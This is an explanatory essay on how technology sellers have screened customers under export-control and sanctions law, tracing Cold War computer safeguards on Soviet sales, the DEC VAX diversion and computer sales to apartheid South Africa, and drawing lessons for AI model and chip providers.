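# How technology vendors have screened their customers, and what AI providers can learn from it

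## What customer screening is and which laws require it

Customer screening means checking who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with a product, before or while serving that customer. It is hardest for sellers of general-purpose technology such as computers, encryption software, network equipment and cloud accounts, because nearly all their customers are harmless and the rest buy much the same products. Companies that sell access to AI models are the latest to face this problem.

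A computer maker might receive two orders for the same machine, one from an oil company that wants to process seismic surveys and one from a weapons laboratory that wants to simulate warheads. A rule based only on the machine's specifications would leave the maker to fill both orders or refuse both. To fill only the oil company's order, the maker has to check the *end user*, the party that will finally use the product, and the *end use*, what that party will use it for. Even then, the oil company might be a front for the laboratory, or might resell the machine to it a year later. Export officials call it *diversion* when a product passes from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, often through a distributor or a shell company.

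Sellers turn customers away because of law, scandal or their own policy. The law may forbid a sale outright or forbid it without a licence. In a scandal, reporters, shareholders or legislators trace a product to a police force or army, and the seller drops a customer it could still lawfully serve. A company may also rule out certain buyers or uses in its contracts and terms of service. These causes overlap, since legislators write rules after scandals and firms adopt policies partly to avoid both. But only a breach of the law brings fines and prison sentences, so lawyers have worked out the legal rules in far more detail than company policies or responses to scandal.

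### Items, countries and lists

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover hardware, software and technical know-how that are "dual-use", meaning they have both civil and military uses. Most sales need no permission. For the others, the seller must apply to BIS for an *export licence*, which allows it to send a controlled item, or the knowledge to make it, to a given foreign party.

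Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on what the product is and where it is going. The regulations' glossary, BIS's *Part 772*, divides the Commerce Control List into ten categories, from nuclear materials through computers and telecommunications to space vehicles. BIS also sorts countries into groups, which help determine which listed products need a licence for which destination. The most important group in recent computing rules is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Products that fall under the regulations but match no entry on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence.

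A control of this kind treats the oil company and the laboratory alike if they are in the same country. End-use controls correct this by taking account of how a product will be used. They can require a licence for a product that would otherwise need none, including EAR99 goods. For example, BIS requires a licence for any item that the seller knows will be used to make chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. A more recent control, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dates from November 2026. It requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip if the exporter knows that the chip will go to a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The exporter needs the licence even if the chip itself never goes to China.

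Other rules apply to named buyers. A *restricted-party list* is a government list of persons and firms with whom dealings are forbidden or need a licence. The best known is BIS's Entity List. BIS keeps separate lists of military end users and of people who have lost their export privileges, and the Treasury has its own list of sanctioned persons. BIS encourages sellers to check every customer against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines these lists, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*. Software can do this check in seconds, but a listed firm can easily evade it by buying through a subsidiary with another name.

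BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed firms, so sellers had to trace ownership as well as match names. It was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* explains that, during the suspension, the restrictions generally apply only to parties named on the lists. BIS still cautions sellers to look for warning signs when an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm places an order.

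### What a seller has to know

A computer maker cannot see inside its customer's laboratory, so many of the rules depend on what it knew. Under the *knowledge standard*, a seller is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of a forbidden use or user. BIS defines knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and officials may infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts. Lawyers writing on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog call this "an equal alternative to actual knowledge" and expect regulators to use it.

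Sales staff work from BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a short guidance text whose published history goes back to 1996, when the US government left much of the vetting of computer buyers to the companies that sold to them. The guidance centres on the *red flag*, an abnormal circumstance that suggests an order is bound for the wrong use, user or country. The standard example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A buyer also raises a red flag by offering cash for an expensive item that is normally financed, declining routine installation and training, wanting a product whose performance it does not understand, or giving a freight forwarder as the final destination. At the start of 2026 the list had 29 entries, and the later ones are more specialised. One describes a new customer that shares senior managers with a firm on the Entity List, particularly if the seller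 used to supply that firm with the same item.

If nothing the firm learns in the normal course of business raises a flag, it may take the customer's word and has no general duty to verify it. Once a flag appears, the firm must inquire into the end use, the end user and the destination, and weigh the answers. It can go ahead with the sale if they explain the flag satisfactorily. Otherwise, it should drop the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait, because shipping anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge. The firm can't protect itself by staying ignorant. BIS warns against "self-blinding", such as telling salespeople not to discuss end use with customers, and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the knowledge of the whole company.

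This standard is weak because a seller need not investigate when nothing seems suspicious, and a competent smuggler can avoid raising suspicion. Resale weakens it further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the firms that build its chips into servers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the goods. The foreign reseller is liable, because US export rules still apply to the goods, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and an extradition to prosecute one.

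BIS can also remove doubt about what a seller knows by notifying it directly. In an *"is informed" letter*, the Commerce Department notifies one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter is confidential and needs no public rulemaking, and BIS instructs that a shipment already in transit must stop until the licence is granted. The best-known example is the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's AI models, whose legal basis Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls novel and uncertain. BIS also sends milder letters. In "supplier list" letters, it asks the recipient to check for red flags and generally gives tailored advice on what to look for. It uses "red flag" letters and "Project Guardian" requests to share what it has learned about foreign attempts to obtain controlled goods.

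Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. This is known as a *deemed export*. If an engineer on a work visa studies controlled design files in a California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. BIS's *Deemed exports* exempts naturalized citizens and permanent residents. A technology company may therefore have to screen its own staff and visitors as well as its customers.

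Sanctions are a separate system, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They forbid dealings with named persons, and in some cases with almost anyone in a given country, largely regardless of the product. They also apply to services, and Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based ones. OFAC can impose civil fines under *strict liability*, meaning a seller is liable for a forbidden sale even if it didn't know the sale was forbidden. A good compliance programme may lower the fine but does not undo the violation.

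Export law also imposes strict liability in some cases. A firm that ships a controlled item without the licence its destination requires can face a civil fine even if it merely misread the list. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) finds that the suspended ownership rule also imposes strict liability. When liability depends on knowledge, a seller gains little by investigating an order that looks normal. Strict liability makes every mistake a potential fine, so sellers check every customer and tend to refuse doubtful ones, including some they could lawfully serve.

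### Know your customer

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules come from banking, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending them to cloud companies. When a person opens an account, the bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and check these against documents or databases. For most companies, US rules also require the bank to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company and one person who controls it. The bank then judges how risky the customer is, watches the account for payments that do not fit the customer's stated business, and reports suspicious ones to the Treasury without telling the customer. These duties apply for as long as the account is open, whether or not anything looks wrong.

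BIS borrowed the phrase "know your customer" (KYC) from banking for its red-flags guidance, but the guidance requires much less than banking rules do. The gap has begun to narrow for AI chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China. One condition is that the recipient run its own "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to examine who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

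### Five questions about any screening system

1. **Who does the checking?** A licensing officer may have intelligence reports that no company will ever see, while the seller knows the customer and the trade but loses money each time it refuses. Outside auditors are a possible compromise. Avellar and Grunewald argue that BIS, with its small budget and outdated technology, needs private firms to share the work, and they discuss auditors whom BIS would accredit, though no such accreditation exists yet.

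2. **What do they check?** It may be identity, ownership, country or use. Use is what everyone cares about, and it is hard to establish from paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low, that of thorough KYC checks as medium, and that of visiting the site to count the chips as high. The visit is also among the most expensive and intrusive methods, and it establishes where the chips are, which is not the same as what they are doing.

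3. **Who stands between seller and user?** Some buyers get their AI chips from Nvidia itself. Others buy from server builders, or from one of many small resellers that a handful of large distributors supply. Each extra link is another party that has to be honest, and the seller at the top may never learn the user's name.

4. **Can the seller see the use?** Once a computer is in the customer's basement, the main recourse is *post-shipment verification*, an official visit after delivery to check that the product is where the seller said it would be. A cloud company is better placed, because it meters its customers in order to bill them. Egan and Heim count this as a large advantage, though a meter shows how much computing a customer does and not what it is for.

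5. **Can the seller withdraw the product?** Nobody can recall an exported chip. A cloud company can suspend an account at any time, so a wrong decision to accept a customer need not be permanent. Many products fall somewhere in between, because the buyer keeps the machine but depends on the seller for spare parts, repairs or software updates.

### What counts as success

Screening worked if it kept the intended targets out, at a tolerable cost to legitimate customers, for long enough to matter.

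Avellar and Grunewald argue that screening is useful even if determined buyers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This seems right, since a laboratory that must pay a smuggler double for half the machines it wanted is worse off than one that can buy from the vendor. But it is hard to tell how well screening works, because investigators can count only the diversions they catch. If they catch none, the screening may be very good, or nobody may be looking for diversions.

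Strict screening systems tend to drive away too many honest customers. An *allowlist*, which refuses everyone except approved users, can keep out nearly all wrongdoers, but it also turns away every honest customer who has not yet been approved. Delays can lose customers too, since an oil company that waits a year for a licence may buy from another seller.

The effect of a refusal depends on *foreign availability*, which means that a refused customer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the controls. If an equivalent is already on sale abroad, a refusal delays the customer by a few weeks and may lose the seller a market. Otherwise, the customer has to go without until a rival supplier develops one. If that takes two years, the value of the delay depends on what the customer, such as a weapons laboratory, would have done with the product in that time.

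## Computers for the Soviet bloc, 1958 to 1989

For much of the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to impose that kind of delay on the Soviet Union. They coordinated their embargoes through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, whose members were Japan and nearly all of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and Flowe understood US membership to rest on a classified executive agreement (*Export Licensing of Computer Equipment and Technology*, 1985). The members agreed on what to keep from communist countries, and each government enforced the decisions under its own law. CoCom itself did not conduct investigations. It often decided late and adopted the least stringent measure that every member would accept, as Letterman complained in *United States Regulation of High-Technology Exports* (1986).

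CoCom began to control computers in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025). A member that wanted to sell an embargoed machine for civilian use could ask the others for a one-time exception. By 1968 the British were proposing to relax the controls themselves for computers not meant for weapons or space work, since geologists and census offices now needed computers too. The American delegate objected that communist countries might use the same machines to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles.

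The Soviet Union was eager to buy foreign computers. In 1967 its leaders made imports part of a plan to speed up the growth of their own computer industry, according to Cappiello's thesis on the period. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories built 800 computers in 1970, while American companies built 16,000.

### Selling a computer and watching it

Western governments kept a strict embargo on computers until 1971, then replaced it with a system of *safeguards*, conditions that let the seller's side monitor a large computer after delivery. In *Safeguarding Détente* (2022), the historian Mario Daniels reconstructed this system from diplomatic cables and congressional hearings.

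ICL, Britain's largest computer company, wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov that had the world's largest proton synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. US officials worried that the Soviets would divert the computers to nuclear test calculations, and in November 1970 the United States vetoed the sale in CoCom. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, but the Defense Department opposed any sale. In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale, provided that Britain enforced the safeguards.

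In March 1974 a secret memorandum signed by Henry Kissinger turned this bargain into general policy. Officials ranked computers by "processing data rate", a measure of speed that they had devised for licensing. The memorandum raised the level at which an application faced special scrutiny from 8 million to 32 million bits a second. Above that level, and for some smaller machines, the buyer had to accept safeguards in the sales contract. Daniels identifies five important ones, which officials combined differently from case to case:

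- Western specialists could inspect the computer on site for a stated number of years, up to ten. They visited the largest machines every month and smaller ones every quarter, or merely kept the right to visit.
- The operators had to record all the machine's computations, down to the split second, and hand the records to the local US embassy. American intelligence analysts then examined them.
- The seller had to reduce the computer's power if officials thought it too large for the stated end use.
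- The contract limited the stock of spare parts on site. Parts broke often, so a buyer that lost its supply would eventually lose the computer.
- In exceptional cases, the seller's employees stayed with the machine full time for years.

Each computer company employed its own inspectors and sent their reports to its home government. The Soviet Union accepted this arrangement in 1971, although it did not admit foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986. The sellers complained more than the buyer did. ICL spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year on the Serpukhov safeguards, and a British delegate to CoCom calculated that ten years of quarterly inspections would cost more than the entire profit on a sale. The Americans replied that the issue was security, not cost, and left the companies to pay.

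IBM's sale to the Kama River truck plant shows how the system worked. The plant was to be the largest truck factory in the world, with a capacity of 150,000 trucks a year. In May 1974 IBM signed a contract for two linked 370/155 computers, each rated at 32.3 million bits a second, just over the threshold. The order soon changed to a single, newer 370/158, rated at 44 million. The largest Soviet-built computer, the BESM-6, reached 13 million. In December 1974 the US government said it would license the machine if the safeguards were sufficient. IBM disliked asking its resident staff "to engage in surveillance", but officials would not reduce the reporting requirements, and the company accepted the terms in March 1975.

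Under those terms, engineers would stay with the computer for three years and have access to it at all times. Monthly inspections would start after delivery and continue indefinitely. IBM would also have to report every month on how the plant was using its computer time.

These measures could establish whether the computer was helping to run a truck factory, but not who would get the trucks. The US government later grew much warier of the customer itself. By 1986, Letterman notes, export rules named the Kama plant specifically, and officials generally refused to license exports to it.

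Inspectors also could not account for every calculation. For Serpukhov, the President's Office of Science and Technology had convened an expert panel to judge how much diversion would matter. It concluded that diverting less than about a quarter of the computer's capacity, over two or more years, would not be worth the Soviets' effort. Foreign specialists working at the institute would probably notice anything larger. The panel could not rule out secret misuse but considered the risk low. A quarter then became the usual threshold. When IBM sold a computer to Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, IBM's staff had to stay for at least three years and until the agency was devoting 75 percent of the system to the stated end use.

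Intourist had first asked for two 370/158s, but officials refused in September 1975 because they thought a system that large would be impossible to safeguard. IBM and Intourist settled on a smaller model, rated at 24.5 million bits a second, and got their licence a year later. In this case, screening changed what the customer could buy, which was more useful than simply approving or refusing the original request.

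### Control Data and the Pentagon

In August 1975 Control Data Corporation, an American rival of IBM, applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service's centre in Moscow, known as Hydromet. The computer was rated at 723.5 million bits a second, more than sixteen times the rating of the Kama machine. The US military used the same model to design nuclear weapons, track missiles and break codes.

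Hydromet had a good civilian reason for wanting the computer. It was one of three main centres in a United Nations weather network, and its forecasts were consistently worse than American ones, mainly because it lacked computing power. Better Soviet data would have improved American forecasts too. Control Data also argued that the sale would support nearly 600 jobs for a year, and that Japanese or West German firms would take the Soviet market if American firms did not. Buyers tended to stay with their first supplier's technology, so losing one sale could shut a company out for many years.

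The company offered stricter safeguards than any before. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, and they alone would hold the source code for a version of the operating system written for this one computer. Any attempt to run other system software would halt the machine and leave a record. Staff in the United States would also monitor the computer in real time over a communications line.

A group of 26 government computer experts unanimously rejected the plan in June 1976. They argued that Hydromet could run secret jobs lasting a tenth of a second each, which no safeguard would detect, and that over time these could add up to a strategically significant calculation. Control Data replied that to steal even ten hours of computer time a month this way, the Soviets would have to run 12,000 such jobs a day, and that this would appear in the monitoring records. The company said a typical piece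 of American nuclear work took 450 hours on a Cyber 76, which at ten hours a month would take almost four years.

Control Data had the stronger argument in this exchange, but its arithmetic was not enough to decide the case. Misuse had previously been measured as a share of a machine's capacity, and a quarter of a Cyber 76 was worth about four Kama computers. A share that had seemed tolerable on a small computer was therefore a serious military asset on this one. Inspectors would have had to be far more precise than before, and the experts doubted that anyone could be. The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977.

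The Pentagon had a broader objection, which J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, had set out in a 1976 report for its Defense Science Board. Bucy's panel pointed out that the safeguards required a company to report violations by its own customer. This gave the company a conflict of interest, and its staff in Moscow had no diplomatic protection if they made an accusation. The panel thought rigorous enforcement unlikely. Its strong objection weakens the best evidence for the system, which was the lack of any recorded Soviet breach.

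Bucy worried even more that Soviet engineers who ran a large Western computer would learn to manage complex systems and might eventually learn to build them. Inspectors could not prevent this, and the United States could not take the knowledge back. Control Data replied that a computer was an application of technology, not the technology itself. Daniels observes some tension in Bucy's position, because the report held that even factory equipment did not by itself convey how to design a product.

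Bucy expected trade to make communist customers more capable, but Control Data, which was working elsewhere in the bloc, expected it to make them dependent. Ella Coon, in Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021), describes how the company licensed communist states to make disk drives, printers and other accessories, while discouraging them from developing their own. It hoped that they would sell the surplus in the Third World and pay it in dollars. Its main venture, in Romania, confirmed neither expectation. The Romanians mostly wanted a good relationship with Control Data so that they could later buy a supercomputer for oil exploration, which Washington would not support. By 1977 the State Department was calling the venture a money-loser.

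Relations between the superpowers were worsening by then, and American sales of large computers to the Soviet Union gradually ended by the close of the decade. US officials resumed on-site inspections of exported computers in the 1990s, through post-shipment verification. In the meantime, the Soviets had other ways to get computers.

### The VAX diversion

In 1981 the US government put Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, on a restricted-party list. Over the next two years he still bought two VAX 11-780 minicomputers and other equipment from the West German subsidiary of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the world's second-largest computer company. Time magazine reported that he bought them through Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled. Both computers then went missing. DEC needed to know who was behind the firm, because checking the name on the order against the list would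 not have stopped the sale.

A second case became public in November 1983. DEC had apparently delivered computer equipment to South Africa, and the equipment had since been shipped to Scandinavia. Police and customs officers in the Swedish port of Helsingborg kept four crates under watch, according to *Computer probe* (1983), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. South Africa and the United States each opened an investigation. In West Germany, officials also seized VAX computers that had been shipped through South Africa and Scandinavia. The Defense Department later traded them to the US Air Force for an IBM computer, which the department used to track export licences. Tech Monitor reported that a sign in the computer room dedicated the centre to the KGB, "which funded this project".

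None of the known stops was in a communist country, so a check on the immediate destination would have found nothing suspicious. In 1984 DEC agreed to pay $1.5 million over its alleged dealings with Mueller, the largest fine yet under the export law. The government suspended $400,000 of it on condition that DEC commit no further violations for three years. Flowe puts the maximum civil penalty at $10,000 per violation, so the fine equaled 150 maximum penalties.

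Mueller's methods were common. The Pentagon's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in diversions, using dummy companies, false end users and falsified licences. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls and so had reason to stress the problem, but DEC's investigators reached a similar conclusion. They found that smugglers often posed as "original equipment manufacturers" (OEMs), companies that buy a computer, add something useful to it and sell the result. An OEM had a normal reason to order in bulk, at a discount, for customers DEC would never meet.

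### The distribution licence

DEC shipped most of its goods abroad under a *distribution licence*, a bulk permit that let a firm send unlimited quantities of certain products to foreign companies approved in advance, without applying for each sale. The licence did not cover shipments to the Soviet bloc. Letterman reports an estimate that 80 percent of American high-technology exports were shipped under such licences. The Commerce Department was already handling about 75,000 applications a year for other exports and could hardly have reviewed these sales one by one.

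Export screening was weakest when goods were resold abroad. A foreign distributor often had no buyer yet when the goods left the United States, so neither the government nor the manufacturer could check the end user.

After the diversions, the government first tightened the terms for DEC alone. The company's two-year licence had expired, and the Commerce Department gave it only temporary ones, which required an end-use certificate for every VAX sent abroad. According to the June 1984 issue of *mgmt memo*, DEC's newsletter for managers, salespeople asked customers what they would do with the computer, clerks in Geneva and Massachusetts collected the answers, and DEC's Washington office passed them to the Commerce Department, which took about ten working days to review them. But an OEM counted as an end user for this purpose, so the certificate didn't have to trace the computer any further,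 and smugglers often posed as OEMs.

DEC tried to close that gap itself. In July 1984 it adopted new contract terms for OEMs worldwide and a checklist covering each firm's shareholders, its managers and where it meant to sell. Review boards for the United States, Europe and the rest of the world then considered each application. They rejected firms that were not clearly real OEMs, according to the newsletter's December 1984 issue. DEC also had a commercial motive, as it had been losing patience with brokers who bought at a discount, resold the machines without support and left DEC to deal with the unhappy customers. That motive probably made the policy easier to enforce, because the sales force did not have to see every refusal as a sale given up for national security.

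In 1985 the Commerce Department revised the rules for all holders of distribution licences. Each needed an *internal control programme*, a set of company procedures for keeping its exports within the law, and the department could audit both the programme and past sales before granting a licence. The conditions of the licence largely determined what the programme had to do. The company had to:

- ship only to foreign firms that the Commerce Department had approved, which normally meant firms with a good record and at least a year of dealings with the exporter;
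- record whether each of those firms was an end user or a reseller, and obtain details of end products and end uses from foreign manufacturers that built American parts into their own goods;
- confine each reseller to its authorised countries, where it generally had to show at least six sales of controlled goods in the previous year;
- hold back certain sensitive products unless the department had approved the specific end user;
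- prevent sales to entities that Soviet-bloc governments controlled, even if they were located elsewhere;
- keep the prescribed records and open them to government auditors;
- tell the department if it dropped a foreign firm for breaking the rules.

The foreign firms needed control programmes too. Existing distributors had to certify by 23 September 1985 that they would comply and have a programme running by 23 April 1986, or lose their place on the licence. Small exporters could ask for relief from some conditions, but not from the requirement for a control programme.

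This was an early form of screening that companies were legally required to carry out. The government approved the seller's procedures and distributors, and the seller then cleared individual orders. The arrangement was more demanding than the later red-flags guidance, because a licence holder had to run its checks whether or not an order looked odd. The holder also had a lot to lose, because without the licence it would again have to apply for permission for each sale.

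The arrangement still depended on honest distributors, because a reseller with false records could pass an audit and auditors could visit only some of the firms. The government also checked exports itself. Customs officers stopped suspicious shipments under Operation Exodus, and around the start of 1985 the President let the Defense Department review certain licence applications for exports to fifteen non-communist countries.

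### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

Soviet computers remained well behind American ones. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. Western governments restricted sales, and Soviet planners responded by importing and copying. The best-known Soviet computer family, the Ryad, copied IBM's 360 series and never caught up with it. Copying saved design work, but the Soviets couldn't start until the original existed, and IBM had newer machines by the time they had a working version.

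In chipmaking, by contrast, the West lost much of its lead. The Pentagon's 1985 paper put the Western lead in microelectronics at ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s and only four to six years a decade later. It attributed most of the Soviet gain to Western factory equipment, of which the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, legally and illegally. If those figures are roughly right, evasion undid about half of the lead in the technology that mattered most for future computers. But the Pentagon's analysts also expected the Soviets to keep needing Western technology, because their system had poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy. Some of the gap would therefore have existed without any embargo, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much.

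ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* gives the harshest assessment of enforcement. It argues that governments overlooked most evasions, even of truly strategic technology, and that the only case to draw a strong American policy response was one in which Japanese and Norwegian companies supplied the Soviets with restricted machine-tool controllers. This seems too dismissive of the VAX affair, which led to a record fine and a certificate for every VAX that DEC shipped abroad. But those measures came after Mueller had been buying for two years while on a restricted-party list, which supports the paper's broader criticism that enforcement was weak.

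*Cold War Computer Arms Race*, from the US Marine Corps University, blames détente more, arguing that academic and economic cooperation gave the Soviets access to dual-use technology and made theft easier. That may be true of exchanges and factory projects, but it fits the supervised computer sales less well. The computers at Serpukhov and Kama were subject to inspections, usage records and rationed parts, and the Soviets are not known to have broken those sales agreements. Mueller got his VAXes through an ordinary sale in West Germany, where nobody monitored the machines after delivery.

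## Computers and cameras in apartheid South Africa

CoCom's embargo did not cover South Africa, whose white-minority government was firmly anti-communist. Opponents of selling it computers feared that it would use them against its own population. Under apartheid, the state classified everyone by race and used this to decide where they could live, work and travel. This took an enormous amount of record-keeping, the task commercial computers did best.

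Campaigners compared this trade with IBM's earlier business in Nazi Germany. Around 1978, IBM Workers United asked shareholders in a leaflet, *To: IBM Stockholders*, whether the company would have sold computers to Hitler. The writer Edwin Black made the fullest case against IBM in his 2001 book *IBM and the Holocaust*. In Jewish Journal's *IBM Response Demanded* (2001), he described a business alliance in which IBM planned with the regime and made it billions of custom punched cards a year. IBM criticised Black's methods and conclusions and said that most of its records from the period were lost or destroyed, according to *IBM and the Holocaust* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Historians accepted much of what Black wrote about the business but doubted how much the machines had contributed to the killing. Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, agreed that punched cards helped the Nazis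 identify Jews in Germany and the annexed territories. But Black also argued that the machines explained why a higher share of Jews was deported from Holland than from France. Friedländer objected that nearly all the foreign Jews in France were deported too, without any such system, and that in most of Eastern Europe the Germans simply ordered Jews to report to a given place. David Cesarani, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, added that the machines only sped up the processing of information people had already collected. Black himself wrote, in a passage quoted on his website, IBM and the Holocaust, that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM.

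### What the computers did

Black South Africans had to carry a passbook, which the police could demand at any time. A central register supported the passbook system, and officials intended to use it to find or identify any black person quickly. The main scholarly account, *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* (Edwards and Hecht, 2010), describes how the register's staff began moving its records to magnetic tape in 1966 and acquired a computer the next year from the British company later known as ICL. IBM had bid for the passbook contract in 1965 and lost.

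Around 1970 the Interior Department started a similar register, the "Book of Life", for whites, Asians and people the state classified as "coloured". IBM won that contract. According to *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* (Conrad, 1982), by 1982 the register held details of seven million people on two IBM 370s. The shareholder leaflet identifies them as 370/158s, the model IBM could sell to the Kama truck plant only under safeguards. South Africa counted as part of the "free world", so until December 1976 an American company could ship a large computer there without an individual licence.

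The government also used computers in the *Bantustans* or "homelands", poor rural territories it set aside for black ethnic groups. It declared some of them independent and stripped their supposed citizens of South African citizenship. The table shows who supplied the main systems. Much of the detail on ICL comes from the Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Computerising Apartheid* (1978), a British pamphlet based on confidential company documents.

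| User | Supplier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Register of black South Africans | ICL | Edwards and Hecht |
| Register of everyone else | IBM | Edwards and Hecht |
| Police headquarters | ICL | Anti-Apartheid Movement |
| Prisons | IBM | IBM Workers United |
| Defence Department administration | IBM | Edwards and Hecht |
| Regional boards running permits for black residents | ICL, Burroughs, NCR, Mohawk Data Sciences | Anti-Apartheid Movement; Conrad |
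| Transkei, Ciskei and KwaZulu homelands | ICL | Anti-Apartheid Movement |
| Atlas Aircraft, a maker of military planes | ICL, later also Sperry | Anti-Apartheid Movement; Conrad |

How the agencies used this equipment is less clear. Edwards and Hecht doubt that police ever carried out the kind of raid American activists imagined, in which an operator called up the names, pass numbers and fingerprints of every black person on a street. The fingerprints stayed in paper files until apartheid ended, and the police found the register nearly useless for tracing wanted men. Officers mostly used the passbook as a pretext for street checks and arrests. Edwards interviewed about two dozen people who had worked in government or the computer industry, and they said that computers mainly made it easier to enter and correct records.

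Some of those people had reason to play down what they had built, and the police destroyed most of their files around 1992. But even routine clerical work mattered to a government that was short of white clerks. According to one US government cable, losing a single computer would mean having to find hundreds of bookkeepers who were not available. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit against IBM cited this cable in their complaint, which is reproduced in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*.

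The police system shows how hard it was to judge a general-purpose computer by its stated use. In 1978 ICL's marketing director wrote that the police would use their two new computers for salaries, personnel records, stores and the recovery of stolen goods and vehicles. The Anti-Apartheid Movement found it inconceivable that the security police would not use them too. Edwards and Hecht's account partly supports both sides. The system's great early success was in recovering stolen cars, but the police had also begun work in 1975 on a database of all wanted people.

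### The American rules, 1976 to 1986

The first restriction on computers came in December 1976, when the United States began requiring American companies to get individual licences to export large computers to South Africa. The State Department could review sales to the police, the military and atomic energy agencies. In November 1977 the UN Security Council made its voluntary arms embargo mandatory, and in February 1978 the Carter administration banned the sale of any American goods or technical data to the South African police or military (Leonard, 1978, *Computing Apartheid*).

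This control depended almost entirely on who the end user was, so it applied to typewriters as much as to mainframes. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979) explains that it also used the knowledge standard. It covered indirect sales through subsidiaries or other companies too.

Britain read the same UN embargo differently and did not restrict computers. When campaigners complained about ICL's sales to Atlas Aircraft, a minister replied that he understood the machine to be a general-purpose administrative computer and not part of a weapons system. The government owned almost a quarter of ICL through a state investment board, so it also had money at stake. The availability of British computers weakened the American ban from the start, because the South African police already bought from ICL and could continue to do so. ICL's South African sales rose by 68 percent in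 1977, compared with an industry average of 25 percent. Leonard thought tighter American rules might be one reason, though only the licensing requirement of 1976 could have had much effect by then. In 1978 some 2,000 ICL workers in Britain went on strike over the sales to the police.

The Reagan administration loosened the rules in March 1982. According to Conrad, officials would now look favourably on computer exports to most South African agencies unless they would use the machines to enforce apartheid. Officials would also generally allow the police and military to receive foreign systems if American parts made up no more than 20 percent of the system. In 1983 the administration named five "apartheid-enforcing agencies" that could not buy computers, which left sellers free to sell to much of the rest of the government.

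In September 1985, with Congress pressing for sanctions, President Reagan issued an executive order with a longer list. The text in the Federal Register (1985) bars computers, software and servicing for:

- the military, the police, the prisons and the national security agencies;
- the state arms maker ARMSCOR, its subsidiaries, and weapons research at the main government laboratory;
- the authorities that ran the passbooks and similar controls;
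- any other agency enforcing apartheid, and any local or homeland body that did the same work.

According to a White House memo held by the Reagan Library, regulations had already banned certain computer exports to such agencies for several years. Congress put a ban into law in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

American officials tried to check how computers would be used. A US policy statement of April 1985, reproduced by South African History Online, mentions regular checks before licensing computers for customers such as the Post Office and the Reserve Bank. But a South African law of 1974 made it a crime to answer business inquiries from abroad without government permission, so a manager who told the Americans what a computer was being used for could be prosecuted.

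### IBM's list of refused customers

In *IBM's Policy*, a June 1985 letter to the Los Angeles Times, IBM's director of information, Siegel, wrote that the company did not and would not sell to the South African military, police, prisons, national security agencies or the agencies that administered passbooks. Siegel called this part of a longstanding policy of not bidding for business when IBM believed its equipment would be used for repression.

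All five groups appeared in Reagan's order three months later, and American regulations already covered at least some of them, so IBM had committed to little beyond obeying the law. It also gave up little business, because the police and the passbook bureau were ICL's customers. The list left out the Interior Department, whose register ran on IBM machines. IBM officials had defended that installation by saying that it did not cover the black population. Conrad replied that it still helped to run the system of racial classification. He was right, because a state that allots rights by race has to record who is white as well as who is black.

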